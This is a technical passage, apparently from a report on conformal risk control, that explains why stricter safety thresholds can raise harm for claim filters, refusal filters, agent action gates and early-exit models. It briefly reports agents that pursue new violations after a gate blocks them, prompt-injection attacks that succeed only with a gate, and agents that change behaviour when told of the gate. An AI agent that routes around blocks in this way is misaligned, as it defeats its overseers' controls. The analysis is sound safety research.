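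| Threshold | Claims kept | Any false claim kept? | False share of kept claims | False claims kept ÷ original claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |

The share of false claims rises from 25% to 100% as the filter removes the true claims and keeps the false one. Angelopoulos gives the same reason for non-monotonicity in tumour segmentation, where moving the threshold changes both the number of correctly marked pixels and the total number of marked pixels.

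Dividing by the number of claims in the original output restores monotonicity, because the threshold cannot change that number. But this loss has the same weakness as the joint error. If the filter reduces a twenty-claim output to one false claim, the loss is only 0.05, even though everything the user reads is false.

Mohri and Hashimoto also allow for outputs that become false again at a stricter threshold, which can happen, for instance, if GPT-4 introduces a mistake when it rewrites the remaining claims as prose. They score each output by the smallest threshold at which it is correct and stays correct at all stricter ones, which in effect makes the loss monotone. They use the same method to guarantee that at least a given fraction of the kept claims is true, but find little benefit from relaxing the requirement this way.

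Checking each claim in a chain of reasoning separately is not enough, because a filter can delete a step that later steps need. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a straight line, where a claim-by-claim filter deleted one of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which set the two equal. The paper calls an output coherently factual if each step follows from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it.

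With a loss of 1 for outputs that fail this standard, a claim-by-claim filter is no longer monotone. Suppose a solution contains a true premise with confidence 0.6 and a conclusion that depends on it with confidence 0.8:

- At a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps both steps and the loss is 0.
- At 0.7, it removes the premise but keeps the conclusion, so the loss is 1.
- At 0.9, it removes both and the loss is 0 again.

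Neither step was false. The stricter threshold created the error by removing the support for the conclusion.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues avoid this by using GPT-4o to map which steps depend on which. Their filter considers only sets that include every step on which a kept step depends. They also require that if one of these sets is not coherently factual, no larger one containing it is either. Shrinking a coherently factual set to another of these sets therefore keeps it coherently factual, so the loss is monotone along a nested sequence of them.

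On mathematics problems, the method met the stricter standard on 90% of outputs while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. Calibration that ignored the dependencies did not meet its target. The result depends on the quality of the maps, because a missing dependency would again let the filter remove a premise but keep its conclusion. Rubin-Toles and colleagues could not enforce their conditions on the maps, but report that GPT-4o's maps satisfied them in practice.

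### Safety filters that also count refusals

A safety filter refuses requests that look harmful, and a larger λ makes it refuse more. If the loss counts only harmful requests that the system answers, it is monotone for the same reason as the joint error. But refusing harmless requests also has a cost, and a developer may want a single loss that covers both:

L(λ) = 1{harmful and answered} + c · 1{harmless and refused}.

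Here c is the loss for refusing a harmless request, where answering a harmful one has a loss of 1. A stricter threshold can lower the loss on a harmful request from 1 to 0, but it can also raise the loss on a harmless request from 0 to c. The linearized selective loss behaves the same way, with right answers in place of harmless requests.

As an invented example, suppose 5 of 100 requests are harmful and c = 0.1.

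| Filter setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 5 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Moderate | 1 | 4 | 0.014 |
| Strict | 0 | 40 | 0.040 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 95 | 0.095 |

For a target of 0.03, only the moderate setting is safe. When no threshold passes, conformal risk control uses the strictest one, which here is the worst of the four settings. So this loss violates the safe-endpoint condition as well as monotonicity.

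Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem in their abstention system by treating errors and abstentions separately. They cap the joint error and choose the threshold that meets the cap with the fewest abstentions. Because abstentions can only increase with λ, this is the smallest threshold that meets the cap. The developer of a safety filter can likewise cap the share of requests that are harmful and answered, and measure refusals of harmless requests separately. The developer can also cap those refusals, since they too change in only one direction, but there may be no threshold that meets both caps.

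Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a similar separation to calibrate their automatic grader. Raising its similarity cut-off makes it accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, so the total number of grading mistakes is not monotone. They therefore calibrate the cut-off by counting only wrongly accepted answers, whose number cannot increase as the cut-off rises.

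## Why can a stricter threshold increase harm in multi-step and agent runs?

When a system answers a single question, a stricter threshold can withhold the answer but cannot change it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file system or a payment service, and each action changes the model's next input. If a stricter threshold blocks the agent's third action, its fourth may be one that it would not otherwise have proposed, and the run can end up causing more harm than it would have under a looser threshold.

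### A backup and a deletion

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server. It copies some records to a backup and then deletes the originals. Before each action runs, a gate gives it a safety score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is below λ. The backup scores 0.7, perhaps because it sends data to another machine. The deletion scores 0.9, because deleting files that have a backup is routine. The loss is 1 if no copy of the records remains.

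| Threshold λ | Backup (0.7) | Deletion (0.9) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | runs | runs | 0 |
| 0.8 | does not run | runs | 1 |
| 0.95 | does not run | does not run | 0 |

The claim-by-claim filter that removed a premise and kept its conclusion failed in the same way. Here, though, the loss also depends on how the agent and the gate respond to the block. The harm occurs only if the agent continues without the backup and the gate still scores the deletion at 0.9. A gate whose scores accounted for the blocked backup might give the deletion 0.2 and block it. That would fix this case, but the loss would be monotone in general only if the scores accounted for every such dependency.

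Some real gates let the agent continue after a blocked action. *LEASH* (2026) describes a robot system whose action gate compares a safety score with a threshold. The gate can block an action but cannot end the task, so the planner chooses another action or stops on its own. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns a blocked action with a short explanation, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state.

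The loss on one task can also change many times as λ grows. If an agent always proposes the same ten actions with the same ten scores, there are at most 11 different runs, because the set of permitted actions changes only when λ passes one of the scores. If each proposal depends on what the gate has blocked so far, there can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different runs, because each proposal can split the remaining range of thresholds in two. The number of changes in an agent's loss could be anywhere from one per case, as in the linearized selective loss, to hundreds, as in the coin-flip loss.

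### Stopping the run at the first blocked action

A gate that ends the whole run at the first action it blocks can restore monotonicity. To see why, fix the task and every random choice, including the model's sampling and the tools' responses. Let a₁, a₂, … be the actions the agent would take without a gate, and s₁, s₂, … their scores.

1. At threshold λ, the run ends just before the first action with a score below λ.
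2. Until then the gate has blocked nothing, so the agent has seen exactly what it would have seen without a gate.
3. A stricter threshold can bring the first block forward but cannot delay it. The stricter run is therefore a prefix of the looser one: the same actions in the same order, ending at the same point or earlier.
4. If harm only accumulates, so that later actions can add to it but never undo it, a prefix contains no more harm than the full run. The loss never rises as λ grows.

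In the backup example, the run at λ = 0.8 now ends before the backup, and the agent never reaches the deletion.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to predict the effect of a stopping gate from the logs of an ungated agent. They replay each run up to the first action the gate would block, count the harm so far and assume that stopping adds none. In three settings, the predicted harm rates matched those of live gated runs within a margin of 0.03.

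The argument holds only if the random choices are the same at every threshold. If the developer samples a new run for each threshold, the stricter run may include a harmful action that the looser run happened to avoid. Setting the same random seed may not be enough. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes running 50 airline customer-service tasks twice, once with a standard agent and once with the same agent inside a wrapper whose gates were switched off. The model and seed were the same, but 14 of the 50 tasks succeeded in only one of the two runs. With a stopping gate, a developer can avoid this problem by recording one ungated run per task and calculating the loss at every threshold from that record, if it shows when each harm occurred.

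The agent must also not react to the gate before the gate acts. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than they had predicted from logs of runs without the announcement. An agent that knows the threshold could behave differently from its first step, and then the stricter run would no longer be a prefix of the looser one.

### A transfer stopped halfway

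Harm can fall as a run continues. Suppose an agent moves money between two accounts with a debit that scores 0.9 and then a credit that scores 0.7. The gate ends the run the first time it blocks an action.

| Threshold λ | Debit (0.9) | Credit (0.7) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | runs | runs | 0 |
| 0.8 | runs | run ends here | 1 |
| 0.95 | run ends here | not reached | 0 |

The run at 0.8 is a prefix of the run at 0.5, as the argument requires. But in the run at 0.8, the money has left one account without reaching the other, and the gate blocked the action that would have corrected this.

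Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a related result about the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that decides on each action before it runs cannot enforce this rule without disturbing compliant runs. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it can interfere with a run that would have confirmed it. Ray shows that such gates can enforce only rules for which every violation becomes final at some definite step. For a loss of 0 or 1, this is the same as requiring that harm only accumulate.

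A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by making the gate score the debit and the credit together, so that the agent carries out both or neither. Databases do this with transactions. Grouping the steps is harder when they involve different organisations, or when the agent doesn't yet know what the second step will be.

### Guarantees that hold the run fixed

Some conformal methods for agents avoid path dependence by defining the loss on actions already recorded. *CORA* (2026), a method for phone agents, gives a proposed action a loss of 1 if it is unsafe and the gate lets it run. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does the same for single fields of a tool call, such as a recipient's address. These losses are monotone because a stricter gate cannot let more of the recorded items through.

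In use, however, the gate still affects which situations the agent reaches and which actions it proposes there, so those actions may not resemble the ones in the calibration set. The remaining problem is exchangeability rather than monotonicity.

Ray also proposes a loss for whole runs, which is 1 if the gate lets through at least one violation. The proof that this loss is monotone assumes that the violations and their scores are the same at every threshold. This assumption holds if the run ends at the first block, but it can fail if the agent continues.

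*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calls monotonicity natural when the threshold controls whether an agent accepts a result, abstains, retrieves documents again or hands over to a person. For accepting and abstaining, this follows from the same argument as for the joint error. But a second retrieval produces a new answer, which may be wrong where the first was right. The loss stays monotone only if it ignores what happens after the second retrieval.

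### Replanning after a refusal

When a gate blocks an agent's action, the agent often tries another way to reach its goal. Ray uses a two-step example to show why records of ungated runs cannot be used to predict what happens after a block. Two agents behave identically without a gate, and the gate gives their actions the same scores. When the gate blocks the first step, one agent does nothing harmful afterward, while the other proposes a new violation.

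Zhao, Xu and colleagues measured what happens after refusals in a sandbox where an agent runs shell commands. They defined harm as the agent carrying out an action that broke the sandbox's rules. They compared an ungated agent with agents behind each of two gates, which refuse risky commands and let the agent try again.

| Gate | Runs with a refusal | Predicted harm if a refusal ended the run | Measured harm with retries |
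|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Looser | 14% | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Stricter | 41% | 10.0% | 16.5% |

The ungated rate and the predictions come from a log of 7,200 ungated runs. Average harm fell monotonically across these three points as the gate became stricter. But the gap between measured and predicted harm grew from 4.3 to 6.5 percentage points, because the stricter gate led more agents to look for another way. At the stricter setting, about two-fifths of the remaining harm came after a refusal. Some of those runs would have caused harm without a gate too, so the gap is not a count of the runs that the gate made worse. The ungated log alone was compatible with 10.0% to 45.1% harm under the stricter gate, so it could not rule out an increase.

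Ray ran a small agent on the same tasks with and without a gate. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Across 389 tasks, one gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. A gate built on a different model prevented 34 attacks, while 5 succeeded only with it. But in a larger test, this second gate intervened on 78% of calls, compared with 12% for the first.

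Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Chance may explain some of them, since the same attack can fail in one ungated run and succeed in another. The airline agent's results also varied between ungated runs.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested gates on 90 airline and retail tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It compared matched pairs of runs, one without gates and one with the full set. In 21 pairs, only the agent without gates changed the database when it should have left it alone, while in 15 pairs only the agent with gates did. The difference was not statistically significant.

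The gates in that experiment also blocked actions that the customers needed. In one retail run, the gate rejected a legitimate order change five times because it received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared after that point. The run ended without the change. A loss that counts failures to take needed actions would increase in such a case.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of guarding: no forecast of an action's consequences, a forecast given to the agent as advice, and compulsory revision of any action that the forecast marked as unsafe. On digital office tasks, advice lowered the safety score for two of four models, while compulsory revision raised it for all four. On simulated household tasks, compulsory revision had mixed effects, and GPT-5.6 Terra's failure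 rate per action rose from 6.1% to 12.7%.

Neither that study nor Ray's experiment varies a single threshold, because the study's levels are different designs and so are Ray's two gates. The shell-command experiment comes closest to plotting harm against threshold, but it has only three points, and harm falls across them. The claim that a stricter threshold can increase an agent's harm therefore rests mainly on the mechanism and on examples such as the backup. The mechanism depends on agents causing harm after refusals, and the measurements do show that this happens.

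### Handing over to a person

Some gates pass difficult actions to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that cannot fix a rejected tool call within the allowed retries triggers an alert, and a person receives the full history of the run.

A loss that penalizes each handover is non-monotone for the same reason as the loss that counted refusals of harmless requests. Setting the penalty to zero would solve this, but people see refusals as a drawback. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that can act, ask or refuse, cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

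A stricter threshold can also increase harm itself by overloading the reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. At a moderate threshold, the reviewer sees 50 actions, eight of them harmful, and wrongly approves one of the eight. With the two that the gate missed, three harmful actions go ahead. At a strict threshold, the reviewer sees 500 actions, including all ten harmful ones, but has to hurry and wrongly approves four of the ten. This loss is difficult to calibrate case by case because the reviewer's decision on one action depends on how many others are waiting.

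Delay can also cause harm. An agent closing a security hole may have to wait an hour for approval while an attacker exploits the hole.

### Removing reasoning steps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a filter could remove steps with confidence below λ before the model reaches its answer. Suppose a model calculating a drug dose writes that the standard dose is 40 mg, with confidence 0.9, and that this patient's kidney disease calls for half of that, with confidence 0.7. With both steps, it correctly recommends 20 mg. At λ = 0.8, the filter removes the second step and the model recommends 40 mg. At λ = 0.95, the filter removes both steps and the model declines to answer. As λ rises, the loss therefore goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

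Rubin-Toles and colleagues apply their dependency maps to finished solutions, where every step is available for comparison. While the model is still reasoning, it has yet to write the later steps, and it will base them on whatever the filter has left. The evidence for this case, too, is an example rather than measurements.

### Stopping computation earlier or later

A threshold can also determine how long a model reasons. If the model stops when its confidence reaches λ, a larger λ makes it reason longer. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) and *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) both use statistical risk control to choose when to stop. More reasoning can correct a mistake, but it can also lead a model to abandon a right answer.

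The prefix argument doesn't apply here, even though the shorter chain of reasoning is a prefix of the longer one when both use the same random choices. The loss depends on the answer at the stopping point, not on harm accumulated along the way.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, measured non-monotone risk in early exiting, a related kind of stopping. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in most of the models they used, and normally answers after the last one. An early-exit model forms a provisional answer at each layer and returns the first answer whose confidence is at least λ.

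Wynn and colleagues wanted to limit the damage from misleading context, such as worked examples with wrong labels in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues had found in 2024 that such context does much of its damage in the later layers, so stopping at an earlier layer can help. If no layer reaches the required confidence, Wynn and colleagues' system answers the question without the context.

Their loss is the error with context minus the error without it. It is 1 if the context spoils a right answer, −1 if it corrects a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. In an invented example, the model's confidence first reaches 0.6 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 28, and goes no higher:

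| Threshold λ | Where the answer comes from | Misleading context | Helpful context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | layer 18 | right, loss 0 | wrong, loss 0 |
| 0.7 | layer 28 | wrong, loss 1 | right, loss −1 |
| 0.95 | question alone | right, loss 0 | wrong, loss 0 |

If the strictest threshold makes the system ignore the context on every question, the loss there is 0 and the safe-endpoint condition holds. But whenever helpful context has corrected an answer at a looser threshold, the loss must rise from −1 to 0 by the time λ reaches that endpoint, so the loss is not monotone even if no context is misleading.

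The experiments covered nine tasks and five models. Eight tasks asked the model to classify short texts:

- film reviews, financial news and tweets about feminism, by the opinion expressed
- two sets of tweets, for hate speech and for attitudes to atheism
- news articles, questions and short descriptions, by topic or type

Wynn and colleagues ran these on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and a version of each that its developers had trained further for early exit. The ninth task, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about passages of text, which T5-Large answered. Its misleading cases were questions that the passage only appears to answer.

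For classification, they used half of each data set for calibration and half for testing, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect worked examples. They replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "river" and "stone" because the models had memorised some of the original data. They allowed exits only in the second half of the layers because the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence in earlier layers.

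Wynn and colleagues show in plots that the risk was non-monotone in λ for many of the models and data sets, but they do not report how large the rises were. A non-monotone risk is more serious than a non-monotone loss because it also rules out the method of Bates and colleagues, which needs only the average loss to be monotone. The models are small and older, so the curves for current models may look different.

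Because of these curves, Wynn and colleagues chose Learn then Test, which tests each candidate threshold for safety and does not require the loss to be monotone. A developer can also replace the loss with a monotone one, as Mohri and Hashimoto did for outputs that become false again at a stricter threshold, so Wynn and colleagues go too far in calling Learn then Test the only viable option.

Wynn and colleagues use a version of Learn then Test that requires losses between 0 and 1, but their losses can be −1. Earlier work on early exit clipped negative losses to zero. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to (loss + 1)/2 and the target ε to (ε + 1)/2, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.525. The rescaled risk meets its target exactly when the original risk does.

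Clipping can change whether the risk meets its target. If context spoils 8 answers in 100 and corrects 10, the original risk is −0.02, well below a target of 0.05. Clipping removes the 10 corrections, so the risk rises to 0.08 and misses the target.

In the experiments, rescaling kept average risk within the target for every model and task, and came closer to the target than clipping. At a target of 0.05, it used 53% fewer layers than clipping on average across the classification tasks, and up to 81.8% fewer on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, the system ignored the context for 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the others. When it ignored the context on misleading questions, the resulting answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

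Rescaling lets improvements on some prompts offset damage on others, which is a drawback for safety. In the example with 100 answers, the target is met even though the context made the answer worse for eight users. Wynn and colleagues suggest clipping when protection from misleading prompts matters more than the benefits of helpful ones. But clipping does not make the loss monotone, since the loss for the misleading case in the table still goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Clipping also does not guarantee that the risk on misleading prompts alone stays within the target, and in their tests it sometimes did not.

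## Can monotonicity be checked from data?

A finite sample can show that a loss is not monotone, but it cannot prove monotonicity, because the condition must hold for every case the system might meet, including those nobody has collected. Certainty requires an argument about how the system works. With data alone, a developer can only put upper bounds on how often the loss rises and by how much.

### Proof from the design of the rule

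Proving that a loss is monotone requires showing two things. First, the outputs must be nested, meaning that whatever the system lets through at one threshold, it also lets through unchanged at every looser one. Second, letting less through must never raise the loss. The joint error of an abstaining system meets both conditions. Handing declined questions to a second model breaks the nesting, because a stricter threshold then adds a new answer. The fraction of kept claims that are false fails the second condition, because removing a true claim can raise it.

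A common way to meet both conditions is to give each item a score and a harm label that don't depend on the threshold. The loss equals the label if the item passes the gate and 0 otherwise, so once tightening the gate blocks an item, its loss stays at 0. The losses in *CORA* and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* have this form, and the latter also sets a separate threshold for each role a tool-call field can play. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also relies on a monotone loss to calibrate a monitor of model outputs.

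*ToolChain-CRC* lists monotonicity as an assumption, but its default loss is monotone by definition. The loss is the failure label of a completed agent run if the system accepts the run, and 0 if it doesn't. A stricter threshold can only turn an acceptance into a rejection, so it can't increase the loss. Monotonicity no longer follows from the definition when the threshold changes the run itself, as it could with the method's alarm, which can interrupt an agent before it finishes.

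Such a proof covers the design but not the code. If a service recomputes its confidence score on every call and gets slightly different values, it can withhold an answer at a threshold of 0.6 and release the same answer at 0.7. Checking the calibration data for rises in the loss is therefore worthwhile even when a proof exists, because any rise points to a bug.

### What a rise proves, and what its absence doesn't

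A single calibration case whose loss rises from 0 at λ = 0.5 to 1 at λ = 0.8 refutes monotonicity. A rise in the average calibration loss also refutes it, because the average can rise only if the loss rises for at least one case. Wynn and colleagues plotted risk curves for early exiting that refute monotonicity in this way. But refuting monotonicity doesn't show that the expected loss exceeds its target.

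A steadily falling average loss does not show that the loss falls on every input. In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) distinguish early-exit networks that improve from layer to layer on average from those that improve on every input. Their plots for image classifiers generally show the average improving, but they cite earlier work in which improvement on every input failed to hold. They claim that a monotone average is enough for the expectation guarantee of conformal risk control.

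The coin-flip loss is a counterexample to this claim, because its average never rises and the rule still misses its target. An early-exit network could in principle have this loss. Suppose the confidence at each layer is a fixed number that grows with depth, and each layer's answer differs from the final one with probability 0.2, independently of the other layers. With 1,000 layers before the last, 99 calibration cases and a target of 0.1, the expected rate of disagreement is 0.186. The problem is much milder in real networks because neighbouring layers usually agree, and Jazbec and colleagues report that the guarantees held in their experiments with only about 100 calibration cases.

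Suppose a developer checks 99 cases and finds no rise in the loss. If the loss rises on 1% of cases in the population, a sample of 99 will contain no such case 37% of the time. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the loss rises on at most 3% of cases, or on at most 0.3% after checking 1,000 cases and finding no rise. These limits assume independent draws from the population that the system will serve. They don't protect against an attacker who searches for the rare inputs on which a stricter gate does harm.

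Statisticians have found a related limit for algorithmic stability, the property that removing one data point barely changes an algorithm's output. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, prove bounds on what any test can establish without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) concludes that with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only universally valid way to certify stability. Neither result is about monotone losses. How often a loss rises is easier to estimate because each calibration case is a separate observation, whereas stability is a property of whole data sets, and the developer usually has only one.

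### Finding the loss at every threshold

To look for rises in the loss, the developer needs each case's loss at every threshold on the grid. This takes little work when the system scores one fixed answer, because after one model call and one label, computing the loss at a thousand thresholds takes a thousand comparisons. If a model rewrites the remaining claims after a filter removes some, an output with 20 claims can have up to 21 versions, and someone has to grade each one.

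For an agent whose run ends at the first blocked action, one recorded ungated run per task is enough, but an agent that continues after a block has to be run again for each threshold. With 200 tasks and 50 thresholds, that could mean 10,000 runs. Some of these are unnecessary because the gate would have made the same decisions in a given run at any threshold above the highest score it blocked, up to the lowest score it allowed.

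The reruns also need to use the same random choices at every threshold. If an agent causes harm in 5% of runs whatever the threshold, and the developer reruns each task with fresh randomness at 50 thresholds, about 92% of tasks will show a rise in loss somewhere. Calibrating on those losses also recreates the problem in the coin-flip example, because the rule searches 50 independent estimates for one that looks safe.

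Logs from a deployed system contain only part of what the check needs:

| System running at threshold λ | Thresholds at which its log reveals the loss |
|---|---|
| Answers or declines; log keeps only the answers given | λ and stricter |
| Answers or declines; log also keeps withheld answers | all, once someone has graded them |
| Agent that stops at the first block | λ and stricter |
| Agent that continues after a block | only those with the same blocks throughout the run |

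The case in the last row is the hardest to check, because months of logs from a single setting may contain no evidence about how the agent would behave at a slightly stricter one.

### A bound for small violations

If the loss rises rarely or only slightly, the guarantee should be only slightly worse. We can derive a bound of this kind from the proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for monotone losses. Take a finite grid of thresholds with a safe endpoint, and let V be the largest rise in a case's loss between any threshold and a stricter one:

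V = max [L(μ) − L(λ)], over all grid points λ ≤ μ.

Since μ may equal λ, V is never negative, and a case whose loss never rises has V = 0.

The threshold λ′, which the proof chooses with the new case's losses known, is at most λ̂ even without monotonicity, so the new case's loss at λ̂ exceeds its loss at λ′ by at most V. The expected loss at λ′ is still at most α. Therefore

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + E[V].

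For a monotone loss, V is always 0, so the original guarantee holds. Increases in the loss between grid points don't matter, because the rule only selects thresholds on the grid.

The developer can compute V for each calibration case. The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so the average of V over the calibration cases is an unbiased estimate of E[V]. If the cases are independent, standard confidence limits for an average also apply.

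Suppose a model rewrites filtered answers as prose, and in 6 of 1,000 calibration outputs the rewriting introduces a false claim at a stricter threshold. The loss is 0 or 1, so the average of V is 0.006. For α = 0.1, the estimated bound on the expected loss is 0.106. Using the 95% upper confidence limit for E[V], about 0.012, raises the bound to 0.112. To restore the bound to 0.1, a developer could measure V on separate cases and calibrate at a target of 0.088, provided the strictest threshold is also safe at that level.

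The coin-flip loss shows how weak the bound can be. With p = 0.2, n = 99 and α = 0.1, it gives:

| Unsafe thresholds N | E[V] | Bound α + E[V] | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.186 |

From N = 100 on, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. It doesn't distinguish N = 100, where the target holds, from N = 1,000, where it fails. More calibration data wouldn't help, because E[V] is a property of the loss and doesn't shrink as n grows. The bound of Aldirawi and colleagues, which depends on the number of thresholds and the sample size, is tighter here, at about 0.28 for N = 100.

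The linearized selective loss is a less artificial example. It rises from 0 to α on every question the model would answer correctly. If the model is right on 80% of questions and α = 0.1, then E[V] = 0.08 and the bound is 0.18. In the earlier example with an uninformative confidence score, the actual excess was below 0.02. Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) warn in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* that a risk can be close to monotone while the losses behind it are far from monotone.

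The bound is loose because V uses the worst pair of thresholds for each case, while λ′ and λ̂ are often close together. Angelopoulos uses resampling to estimate a stability measure that compares only thresholds the rule would choose, and E[V] is an upper bound on that measure. So a small average V is good evidence that the uncorrected rule is nearly safe, but a large one is little evidence either way.

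### When the strictest setting does harm

The bound still requires a safe endpoint, where every case has a loss of at most α. *ToolChain-CRC* and *CORA* meet this requirement by definition, because their losses are zero whenever the system holds back.

But refusing can do harm. Suppose someone describes sudden weakness on one side of the body and asks whether to wait until morning. The right answer is to call an ambulance, and a system that replies "I don't know" may delay their treatment by hours. If the loss counts that harm, it could be 1 at the strictest threshold.

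Stopping an agent midway can also do harm at the strictest threshold on the grid, because that threshold may not block every action. A gate that blocks everything ends the run before the first action, so it can't leave a task half done. In the earlier money-transfer example, suppose the grid ends at 0.95 and the debit scores 0.97 instead of 0.9. The transfer then stops halfway even at the strictest threshold.

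A setting can meet a loss target on average but exceed it on some cases. Suppose 2% of questions are urgent, and declining has a loss of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. A system that always declines has an average loss of 0.02, well below a target of 0.1. The theorem's condition still fails, because it requires the loss to be at most 0.1 on every question, and the loss on urgent questions is 1.

The proof uses the condition to ensure that λ′ exists. If the endpoint is safe only on average, the mean loss over the n + 1 cases may exceed α at every threshold. We can then take λ′ to be the strictest threshold, and the bound gains a third term:

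E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α + E[V] + E[max(0, M − α)],

where M is the mean loss of the n + 1 cases at the strictest threshold. In the example with urgent questions and n = 99, this term is below one in a million, because M exceeds 0.1 only if at least 11 of 100 questions are urgent. Declining an urgent question that the model would have answered correctly also raises the loss, so E[V] can be as large as 0.02. The bound is therefore about 0.12. With a target of 0.01 the situation is worse, because a developer who found no passing threshold would fall back on a setting with twice the permitted risk.

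Even with a monotone loss, the guarantee can fail if the endpoint is only just safe on average. Suppose harm occurs in 12% of cases under the looser of two thresholds and in 10% under the stricter one, with the 10% contained in the 12%. With 99 independent calibration cases and a target of 0.1, the looser threshold passes in about 24% of draws, and the stricter one is used in the rest. The expected loss across all draws is about 0.105, which exceeds the target.

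Aldirawi and colleagues assume only that the endpoint is safe on average, and their bound allows for the resulting error. Calibration data can support this weaker condition but not prove it. In their object-detection test, the average loss at the strictest threshold was about 0.32, against a target of 0.33, and they acknowledge that this estimate doesn't establish the condition. The stronger condition would fail on any image where the detector missed every object at that threshold, because the loss on such an image is at least 0.65.

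The loss at the endpoint is harder to measure for refusals than for object detection, because the log of a declined medical question doesn't show what the person did next. Setting the loss for refusals to zero makes the endpoint safe by definition but doesn't reduce any harm they cause. A developer can make the endpoint safer by changing what the system does at its strictest setting. A medical system could reply to possible emergencies with the number to call, and a payment agent could reverse a debit if it can't complete the credit.

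## What happens if the loss is replaced by a monotone one?

A developer can replace a non-monotone loss with one that never rises and leave the rest of conformal risk control unchanged. The developer can derive the new loss from the old one so that the guarantee holds for both, but this can make the system far too cautious. Alternatively, the developer can control a different quantity that is already monotone, but the user then gets a guarantee about that quantity instead of the original loss.

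### Taking the largest later loss

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the first option, known as monotonization. For each case, the developer replaces the loss at λ by its largest value at λ or any stricter threshold:

L̃(λ) = max L(μ), over all thresholds μ ≥ λ.

As λ grows, fewer thresholds remain to take the maximum over, so L̃ never rises. The developer applies the ordinary rule to L̃ and gets a threshold λ̃. The original loss is then under control for two reasons:

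1. L(λ) ≤ L̃(λ) at every threshold, because λ is one of the thresholds in the maximum.
2. L̃ is monotone, so the original theorem applies to it and E[L(λ̃)] ≤ E[L̃(λ̃)] ≤ α.

The maximum loss B stays the same. At the strictest threshold L̃ equals L, so a safe endpoint stays safe.

For the coin-flip loss with a thousand unsafe thresholds, monotonization reduces the expected loss from 0.186 to about 0.0005, as does a search from the strict end. This doesn't sacrifice any usefulness, because only the strictest threshold was safe.

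Monotonization overstates the loss when a looser threshold is safe but a stricter one causes harm. In the backup example, the agent lost the records at λ = 0.8 but not at 0.5 or 0.95. Monotonization also assigns a loss of 1 to the harmless run at 0.5, because the stricter gate at 0.8 would have caused harm.

The harms counted against a setting because of stricter ones add up across tasks. Suppose a gate has ten settings, plus one that blocks everything. Each of the ten causes harm in 4% of tasks, but in a different 4% each time. The monotonized risk is 4% at the strictest of the ten, 8% at the next and 40% at the loosest. All ten meet a 10% target, but the developer could use only the strictest two, even with unlimited calibration data. In the object-detection test of Aldirawi and colleagues, monotonizing the loss raised the mean number of reported objects from 5.1 to 12.6.

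If the loss rarely rises, replacing L with L̃ increases the average loss only slightly, because L̃ exceeds L by at most V, the case's largest rise in loss. In the earlier example where rewriting introduced a false claim in 6 of 1,000 outputs, monotonization adds at most 0.006 to the average calibration loss at any threshold. With L̃, the guarantee is exactly α, and there is no need to estimate E[V] or lower the target.

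A coarser grid also lowers the monotonized risk, because there are fewer stricter thresholds at which the loss can rise. If the developer of the ten-setting gate had considered only three settings (the loosest, one other and the one that blocks everything), the loosest would have a monotonized risk of 8% and could pass. The developer has to choose such a grid before looking at the calibration losses.

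Rerunning an agent with fresh randomness at each threshold makes the monotonized loss larger. In the earlier example, where 5% of runs cause harm at each of 50 thresholds, the monotonized loss at the loosest threshold is 1 on about 92% of tasks.

### Why it fails for the selective error

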